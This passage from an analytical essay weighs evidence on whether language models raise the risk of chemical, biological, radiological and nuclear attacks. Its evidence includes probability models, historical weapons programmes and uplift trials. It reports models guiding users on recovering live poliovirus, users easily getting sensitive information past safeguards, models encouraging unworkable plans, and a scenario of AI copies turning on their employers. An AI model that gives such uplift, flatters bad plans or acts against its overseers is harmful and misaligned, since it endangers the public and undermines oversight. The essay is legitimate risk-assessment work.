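Most of these conjectures do not apply when an attacker only wants advice from a model. Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined character, and therefore a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but can carry out a shooting at most. There are rare exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the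 FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model will give an expert's ability to anyone who can rent it, including people who already have the motive. He imagines the model guiding someone of average ability over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair.

A made-up example illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose that out of 100 million adults, 1 in 100,000 (1,000 people) wants to commit mass murder and 1 in 10,000 (10,000 people) has the skill to make a weapon that could do it. If motive and skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. It would be lower if skilled people are less murderous than average, as Amodei thinks. If a model then gave the skill to a tenth of the people with the motive, about 100 people would have both, without anyone becoming more violent.

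Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned around 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put terrible powers within reach of individuals, because using these technologies would not require large facilities or rare materials. A quarter of a century later, no individual has carried out an attack on the scale that Joy feared. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), a report by the news site Transformer, adds that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use such a weapon.

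This record supports Amodei's premise that skilled people rarely want to kill. But his conclusion depends on how many unskilled people would attack if they could, and the record provides little evidence about that.

Amodei himself raises what he thinks is the best objection, that violent people may not want to use a model this way. A biological attack may well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and does not suit the military fantasies that many killers have. It might also take months of patient work. He considers this flimsy protection because motives change, ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 will spend a long time preparing, and even a very rare motive only has to appear once.

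Amodei's reply works better for organised groups than for loners. A long and delicate project takes discipline, among other things, just as a career in virology does, and Amodei himself says that the loner lacks discipline as well as skill. A model can supply knowledge, but it cannot do much about a user who gives up after a week. Aum Shinrikyo had patience and money, so expert advice might have made more difference to it. Also, if a motive appears only once, it leads to a disaster only if that one attempt succeeds.

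### One model, many copies

A language model can serve millions of people at once, whereas a bomb goes off once and a warhead can be in only one place. The model can also help one person forge an email, another write malicious code and a third understand a poison, while a warhead has a single use. Among physical weapons, only a contagious pathogen multiplies in a similar way, and it spreads just one kind of harm. Copies of a model also share its faults. If someone finds wording that gets past the model's refusals, it will probably work for other users until the developer fixes the fault, and the developer cannot fix copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

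If AI systems acted on their own, their copies would form a workforce. Karnofsky reasons that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one can use the same machines to run many copies. Assuming that a system able to do any remote worker's job arrives around 2036, he calculates that its developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He concludes that people should worry about such a population even if none of the copies is smarter than a human, just as they would worry about hundreds of millions of skilled, hostile people on another planet who had internet access. The AI Futures Project similarly says that, even without superintelligence, humanity would face minds as capable as its most brilliant members and "mass-produceable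 at will".

The size of the population follows from a simple division, which *Counting AGIs* sets out as

available computing power ÷ computing power needed per copy.

Estimates of how many AI workers could run at once are uncertain and vary widely. Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. They compare this with an older method, which assumes that each worker needs as much computing power as a human brain and gives only about 100,000. Epoch AI's page *Economic impact of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones.

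Karnofsky's numbers no longer look far-fetched, but his conclusion also requires each copy to be as capable as a skilled remote worker, and the copies to act together even though rival companies and governments own the chips. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that his picture of AI workers turning on their employer leaves out the geopolitical setting and the messiness of real events. Hinton gave a reason to expect coordination when he told the journalist Ben Lazarus that once one agent learns something, all the others know it instantly. Today's language models do not generally work that way, because their weights stay fixed after training. What one copy learns reaches the others only if it sends them the information as text or the developer retrains the model.

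For malicious users, copying matters because small chances add up. If n people attempt an attack and each has an independent chance q of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is about 1% over a hundred attempts and about 63% over ten thousand. Amodei reasons similarly. He would bet against an immediate attack once the means become widely available, but he sees a serious risk after millions of people have had them for a few years.

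The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. If every attacker needs the same material and none of them can get it, they all fail, and giving the model to another million people doesn't make success more likely.

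## How much of a weapon is knowledge, and how much is material and skill

Some weapons require material that any attacker would struggle to get, but others don't. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas someone can grow a bacterium from a tiny sample. A language model produces text, so it can help only with the parts of the work that text can improve.

A threat chain is the sequence of stages that must all succeed for an attack to cause harm, from intention through materials and production to delivery. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) says that information is only one part of the biological chain, and that no harm can follow until somebody has tested and released a physical agent. It concludes that the models of 2024 added no meaningful risk beyond what the internet already posed. Developers have since replaced those models, so that conclusion is out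 of date. The paper also notes that nobody had worked out in detail how better information changes the chance of harm across the whole chain. Much of the disagreement about models and weapons comes from that gap.

### What holds an attacker back

The scarcest requirement for a nuclear weapon is the material. Designing and building the weapon also takes skill, but even a skilled attacker can't build one without the material.

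A radiological weapon takes little design knowledge. In 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open a radiation source from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was, and four people died. A deliberate attacker's main difficulties are obtaining a strong enough source and handling it without being killed or injured by the radiation. Explanations don't help much with either. The harm is usually local.

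Chemical weapons have no ingredient as hard to make as plutonium. Much of the chemistry is published, and many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, although governments now control the most dangerous ones. An attacker needs some training in chemistry and equipment that can safely contain a poison. The attacker also needs a way to spread the poison and a large amount of it, because a chemical does not multiply as a germ does.

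A pathogen does multiply, so quantity is less of an obstacle at the start. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) write that biological work, unlike nuclear and radiological work, uses naturally abundant substances and common laboratory equipment that people of modest means can get. They consider the skill to carry out complex lab procedures one of the main barriers for novices.

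A model that only supplied facts would therefore matter least for nuclear and radiological weapons and more for chemical and biological ones. How much more depends largely on whether a model can also teach skill.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, before China had tested its first bomb, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret project to see whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon from published information alone. Analysts at the time used "Nth country" to mean whichever state might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has released redacted files from the project.

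The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They had to communicate in writing with the committee that supervised them, so that nobody's facial expressions could reveal that they were on the right track.

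The laboratory expected the project to last a year, but it took nearly three. The physicists chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting. In April 1967 experts judged their design on paper, in a "hypothetical test". Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told him the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

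This is good evidence that design knowledge was not the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon even in the 1960s, at least for a state that could hire good physicists. A language model can't add much for people who can already learn what they need from a library. But Frank placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. A model might let weaker physicists get as far, or let equally good ones finish sooner.

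Nobody built the device. The project estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million at the prices of the time and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive still regards access to plutonium or enriched uranium as the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Skill that people cannot write down

A written design also leaves out what people learn only by building a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue from historical records and designers' recollections that this tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented.

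According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, because he thought the job would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to do engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article for the CIA's journal, notes that the Soviet Union took four years to make its own bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed, despite having documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the American project. Dennis also describes the Livermore laboratory, which opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two test devices still failed, and one did not knock over the tower it stood on. He reports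 that the American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

Some of these examples have other explanations. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry in those four years, so its delay had as much to do with material as with skill. Livermore's designers were trying new materials and techniques, which makes failure less surprising. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but a determined state can relearn the skills on its own.

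The difference between designing and building also explains how three newcomers at Livermore could succeed without access to secrets, about a decade after its professionals had failed with every secret available to them. The newcomers only had to satisfy expert reviewers, while the professionals had to make a device explode. Many tests of language models resemble the newcomers' task, because they end with a written plan that experts grade.

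### State programmes and a cult

Tacit knowledge may matter even more in biology, because living organisms can change or die depending on how people handle them. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past state and terrorist programmes and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee a weapon. Success also depended on management, how the work was organised and the social environment. Secret programmes did worse because their staff could not talk freely and so learned little from each other.

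The Arms Control Association's review of her later book contrasts the American programme before 1969, in which scientists could pass on knowledge and solve problems creatively, with the Soviet programme after 1972, which compartmentalised its staff. The book estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion on biological weapons over about sixty years. Its scientists loaded several long-known agents into bombs, but their work on engineered pathogens, the main aim of the last two decades, never got beyond an exploratory stage.

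These results are disappointing partly because the standards are high. An army wants a weapon that it can store for years and use reliably, but a terrorist might settle for much less. Secrecy might also be less of a hindrance if conspirators could ask a language model what they cannot risk asking a colleague, though the company that runs the model may have a record of the conversation.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, is especially informative because it tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs these efforts with help from insiders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Between 1990 and 1993 it repeatedly released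 what it hoped were dangerous biological agents, apparently without hurting anyone. Its two main sarin attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995, killed about 20 people and made thousands ill.

CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) covers the launch of the research, where Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained how chemical work differs from biological work. In chemistry, he said, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", while growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel. The virologist who led the cult's biological work had little experience of bacteria. For its chemical work, the cult could also buy suitable equipment and materials on the open market.

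Bleek agrees that tacit knowledge mattered, but his account makes it hard to say how much. He thinks the cult's biological efforts most likely failed because it never obtained a harmful strain, so it may have lacked the right material from the start. He expects it would have failed at a later stage even with such a strain. He blames the cult's struggles as much on its bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and warns that another group might be less inept.

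The chemical programme also fell short of what the cult wanted. Transformer reports that the cult's Tokyo attack could have killed hundreds of people or more if the release had gone as originally planned. David Manheim, who runs an organisation concerned with long-term risks, told the site that the cult had not worked out where and how to release the sarin. The cult had the material and enough skill to make a weapon, and with better planning it might have killed many more people.

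### Whether a model can put skill into words

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge offers much less protection than many people think. In an earlier version of the paper, they say that the usual safety assessments rely on imperfect benchmarks (the standard sets of questions that developers use to test models) and wrongly assume that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge.

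According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, the argument starts by defining tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily articulate. Once someone has put it into words, it is no longer tacit. The paper then breaks the skill needed for such a project into separate capabilities and argues that a model could give guidance in words on each.

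Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who killed 77 people in 2011 with a bomb and guns. He had no real scientific training, yet he carried out difficult chemical syntheses and built the bomb using information from the internet. In his notes, he describes choosing between alternatives, getting around practical constraints and repeatedly working out what had gone wrong. Many people would expect this kind of judgement to require an apprenticeship. According to the blog post, Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

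The case shows that a determined amateur can teach himself a dangerous craft, but it is a single success, and we rarely hear about people who try and give up. It also comes from chemistry, where Danzig would expect written instructions to be more useful. Bleek notes that Breivik's manifesto also promoted biological weapons, but that no evidence has emerged that he obtained anthrax bacteria or could produce them. Breivik managed with the internet alone, so his bomb is an example of what people can do without a model's help.

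Brent and McKelvey also tested three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their dialogues, the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. Brent and McKelvey treat this task as a test case for other viruses, and conclude that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. If so, this is presumably more true of the much more capable models that have replaced those three.

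The most direct reply is that a person can receive accurate guidance and still be unable to use it. Brent and McKelvey could recognise a correct answer, but a novice often cannot. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that a user who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, adds that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The article says that working out why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix it, is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

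Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection weakens as models make fewer mistakes, since users have less need to detect bad advice when it is rare, but it is still serious for long procedures. If a model is right 95% of the time at each of 20 steps, and the user can't catch its errors, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%.

Brent and McKelvey's definition is also less conclusive than it seems. A learner who has been told how to ride a bicycle by a good instructor will still fall off, but may fall less often, and people have taught themselves to ride without an instructor. The practical question is how much practice an attacker needs, and whether he can get it before he runs out of money or patience, or the police find him.

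The practice needed can also fall for reasons unrelated to language models. Dennis recalls that each laboratory once needed a technician with "golden hands" to run PCR, a method of copying DNA. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that any laboratory can buy. In a book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns against expecting this everywhere, because new machines rarely automate a whole task and their users must still be able to spot errors. But skill that was scarce in the 1990s may be less scarce now.

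### A threat chain in numbers

Some invented numbers show why it matters which stage a model improves. Suppose that an attacker has a 0.2 chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge, a 0.3 chance of obtaining the materials, a 0.1 chance of having enough skill and a 0.5 chance of delivering the weapon. If these chances are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.003,

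or 3 in 1,000. If a model raises the chance of acquiring the knowledge to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the total becomes 0.012. Now suppose that the weapon needs a very scarce material, so that the chance of obtaining it is 0.0001 instead of 0.3.

| Chance of obtaining the materials | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 4 | 0.009 |
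| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 4 | 0.000003 |

The model makes success four times as likely in both cases, but it adds 3,000 times as much risk per attempt when the materials are easier to get.

A model's contribution to harm also depends on severity, which can offset this difference. If the weapon made from easily obtained materials would kill 100 people and the other weapon would kill 300,000, the model adds 0.9 expected deaths per attempt in each case.

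An adviser also helps less when a state is already likely to acquire the knowledge without it. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that a capable state already had a high chance of acquiring the design knowledge for a nuclear weapon. If that chance was 0.8, even a perfect adviser could only raise it to 1, which multiplies the chance of success by 1.25.

Brent and McKelvey in effect claim that a model improves skill as well as knowledge. If it raised the chance of having enough knowledge to 0.8 and the chance of having enough skill from 0.1 to 0.3, the first total would become 0.036, twelve times the original. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that novices can't use the advice well, the total would stay much closer to 0.012, or even below that.

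The starting numbers also depend on the attacker. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, but still be held back by their lack of expertise and practical ability. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment, so the same information is more useful to it. An insider at a laboratory may already have the materials and skill, and can get around checks that would stop an outsider.

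### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The calculation treats the stages as independent, but knowledge can affect success at the other stages. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduces a set of questions for measuring hazardous knowledge in models, argues that some knowledge helps people get past obstacles to obtaining equipment and materials. It adds that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce those obstacles in future. The multiplication is still exact if each number is the chance of completing a stage given success at all the earlier ones, but then a model that improves knowledge may change several numbers at once.

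Another error is to multiply averages taken across different attackers, which can make an attack look much less likely than it is. If one group in ten has a 0.9 chance at each of two stages and the other nine always fail, the average chance at each stage is 0.09, and multiplying these averages gives 0.0081. The actual average chance of completing both stages is 0.081, ten times as high, because the same group is good at both.

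People also try again when they fail. With five independent attempts at the skill stage, the original chance of 0.1 becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. That raises the total from 0.003 to about 0.012, so persistence alone would increase it as much as the model did by improving knowledge. But Aum tried biological weapons repeatedly, and if it never had a harmful strain, repeating the same work could not have succeeded. A model could make the next attempt more likely to succeed if it correctly explained why the last one had failed.

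Each new attempt also takes time and may attract attention. In 1990, Japanese police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but Bleek reports that the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. So delay can protect people even when an attacker would eventually have acquired the skill.

A model may also change how many people try. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If a model made success four times as likely and led three times as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks would rise twelvefold.

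Attackers' beliefs about how difficult a weapon is to make can also lead them to switch to another. After his followers repeatedly failed with biological weapons, Aum's leader decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, and the cult turned increasingly to chemical weapons. A model that accurately described the difficulties of biological work might likewise discourage an attacker or lead him to try something easier. A model that praised a bad plan could keep him working on it for months. The Hindustan Times article reports that Anthropic's evaluators saw the company's models encourage and elaborate on experts' unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives.

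## What controlled trials have measured

An uplift trial measures how much a language model helps people with a task. Researchers recruit volunteers, divide them at random into two groups and set both the same task. One group may use a model, and the other has only the baseline, usually internet search. Random assignment should spread talent and patience about evenly, so if the group with the model does much better, the model is the most likely reason.

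How much a trial's result shows depends on keeping AI out of the baseline, on who the participants are, and on the endpoint, which is the outcome the researchers decide in advance to count. A result from beginners is a poor guide to how much a trained biologist, who knows better what to ask, would gain. The endpoint might be a correct answer to a question, a plan that experts rate highly, or a flask of living cells, which is the only one of the three that requires physical work.

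The difficulty of the task also affects what a trial can detect. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that few or no participants can finish without a model, since a model can't add much if most people would succeed anyway. But if hardly anyone can finish the task with a model either, the trial will probably miss help that is real but moderate.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises two trials from 2024 that found no clear effect from access to a language model. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a model and some with only the internet, and the plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64). If the model had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear 64% of the time, and researchers usually look for a figure below 5%. OpenAI's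 trial of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild improvement, which was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Both results are now mainly of historical interest. RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, and neither trial involved laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, models were scoring higher than biologists on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this by the non-profit Active Site.

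The trial ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA.

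The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. They blocked language models on the second group's devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to stop dangerous answers, so a poor result could not be due to those filters.

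All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. After that, they were taught only safety. They knew what they had to produce but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

Hong and colleagues registered completion of the core sequence (the cell, DNA and virus tasks) in advance as their main endpoint. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

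The models looked more useful for parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. People with models also finished the task about six days sooner on average.

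Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in the DNA task, a larger share of the group with models succeeded than of the group without. These 21 results are not independent, because a person who never starts a task also fails all its later steps. Still, they suggest that the models helped people get started. That could matter for an attacker who has more than eight weeks, if he can eventually learn the later steps.

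Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that success was 1.42 times as likely with a language model as without one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would complete a task using the internet, the best guess is that about 28% would do so with a language model, but the interval allows for anything from 15% to 52%. They estimated an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This analysis deserves less weight than a planned test because they added it after the fact, when so few people had completed the tasks.

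### Four completions against five

If two more people in the group with models had finished the core sequence, that group would have had the higher completion rate. Its rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters or with models more than doubling it.

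The trial's result was less certain than its designers had planned. They had expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the sequence. Outside forecasters also expected too many people to complete it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the survey's forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them.

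A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, given the completion rate in the internet group. Doubling the odds would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would have missed an improvement that large nearly two times in three. It had 73% power to detect a tripling. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against moderate uplift.

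Romero-Severson and colleagues had already run a much smaller laboratory trial, published in December 2025. Over three days, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it.

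That looks like a large difference, but with ten people it could easily be luck. If the model made no difference and four of the ten were going to finish anyway, the chance that at least three of the four would fall in the group with the model is

(50 + 5) / 210 ≈ 0.26.

Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four of the five volunteers with the model and three of the five without it had succeeded after a second attempt, but their account of who succeeded on the second try adds up to only two without it. Experts gave brief guidance to anyone who was stuck, so the trial did not measure what novices could do alone. The researchers present it as a pilot and argue that such studies should focus on how a model helps or misleads people. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

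### Better answers than the experts

Results from on-screen tests are much more favourable to the models. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Hindustan Times reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it in 2025. By May 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help.

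Open-weight models have also scored higher than the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 107 questions that do not require images, taken from a newer version of the test. Experts scored 21.1% on them. Beam, the company's first open-weight model, scored 52%, and GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, the highest of the 13 models.

An expert score of 22% doesn't mean that virologists are wrong about most things in their field. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a person gets credit only for choosing every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose that a question has six statements and that someone judges each of them correctly 78% of the time. If these judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

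0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23.

Someone who judges each statement correctly 91% of the time would score 0.91⁶, or about 57%. So a model can score more than twice as high as the experts while being only moderately better on each statement. The scoring rule is still defensible, because small differences like this also accumulate in long laboratory procedures.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how well novices do such work with a model's help. "In silico" means on a computer. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the problem sets also had results from experts working without models, and the novices with models did better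 than the experts on three of them.

The study had 57 participants, but ten people without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models over two months. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and typically did one task each. The effect is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten people are a narrow sample of novices, and some participants had tested language models before. A few also found questions from two of the public tests online.

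Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 28%, which is higher than the experts' score but far lower than what the latest models score alone. Part of that gap is because the latest models are newer than the ones the novices used. The rest suggests that novices lost some of the benefit by asking poor questions or overruling good answers. The models' safeguards were a minor obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

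### Planning attacks in four domains

Most uplift trials are about biology. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, reported a study in July 2026 that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. It had 527 participants and used a model that had not yet been released to the public.

Except in the nuclear part, participants needed at least one relevant college course, but they could not have finished a degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan in the role of a fictional attacker. In three of the domains, the attacker was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, he was a smuggler with $75,000 who wanted to acquire enough material for one weapon and take it across a border. The nuclear results therefore don't show whether a model helps anyone design or build a bomb.

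Each domain had three groups. The crossover group planned for six hours with internet search, then returned on another day to spend four hours revising the plan with the model. The control group planned with search and did not return. The treatment group had the model from the start. Comparing the treatment group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans shows whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch. Comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision shows whether it helps people improve an existing plan.

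Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime rated each plan without knowing whether a model had contributed, and more experts joined when the four disagreed strongly. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement on at least one measure was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale. The improvement also had to appear in both writing and revising a plan.

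| Domain | Crossover / control / treatment | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction from the model | Rated chance of delivery, with historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 / 47 / 45 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) |
| Biological | 45 / 45 / 49 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) |
| Radiological | 43 / 42 / 35 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) |
| Nuclear smuggling | 45 / 44 / 46 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) |

(The groups add up to 531, four more than the stated total.)

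Only the radiological domain met the criteria for material uplift. People who revised the chemical plans with the model improved them in some practical respects, but did not improve the science. The biological results were the least concerning. After the radiological result, the developer added training data and changed its content filters, and the altered model no longer met the criteria.

Requiring improvement in both comparisons is a sensible precaution, because the comparison between original and revised plans has a weakness. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from four more hours of work. The comparison between people who started with the model and people who started without it does not have this problem. However, the requirement means that "no material uplift" can include real help that appeared in only one of the comparisons.

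Models often gave expert-level instruction even where they provided no material uplift. In the chemical domain, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than a specialist teacher's in 69% of cases, yet the chemistry in the plans was no better than in those people made with a search engine. Good instruction helps little if people don't absorb it in six hours or could have found the same information online.

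The last column compares the experts' average estimate of the chance that a model-assisted plan would deliver the weapon (or the smuggled material) with the share of known plots that got that far. For radiological plots, that share is three of 42, which is very easy to exceed. The comparison also has no control group, so it cannot show how much of the plans' quality came from the model.

The radiological plans improved most, which is surprising because advice alone cannot supply a radioactive source. One possible reason is that a radiological weapon needs less manufacturing than a chemical or biological one, so a good written plan is a larger share of the work. But the experts rated the plans only on paper and nobody tried to carry them out, so an expert's estimate is not evidence that a novice could obtain a source.

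Reflection AI ran a much smaller planning trial for its Beam report, published in November 2026. Twenty people without scientific training each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert scored the plans against 14 requirements. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

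Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Most participants scored zero, which supports this conclusion for them. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over that usual baseline. It was designed to test whether Beam would add to the risk from a model that anyone can already download. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and refusals may have affected the results. On a separate set of dangerous requests, Beam refused about 65%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%.

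The score of 56 also matters, because an attack needs only one capable attacker. If a model gives nine users no help and the tenth a great deal, the median benefit is zero. A trial with ten people in each group cannot show whether such a user is one in ten or one in a thousand, or whether that user would have done nearly as well with a search engine.

### Between the screen and the bench

Some of a model's knowledge fails to reach novices even at the planning stage, before any lab work begins. Beam answered more than half of the virology questions correctly, yet nine of the ten novices who used it could not produce a plan that scored any points. A test question already states the problem in the right technical terms, while a novice has to identify the problem, describe it, and decide whether to believe the reply.

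The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had the same difficulty for eight weeks. Those with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think less of the help they got, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing something.

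Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory techniques, such as keeping a culture uncontaminated or judging cell health by eye, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. If so, models fall short partly because they can't show someone what to do. Developers could narrow that gap by changing how models communicate, even if the models learned no more biology.

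### Physical skill, or old models and unpractised users

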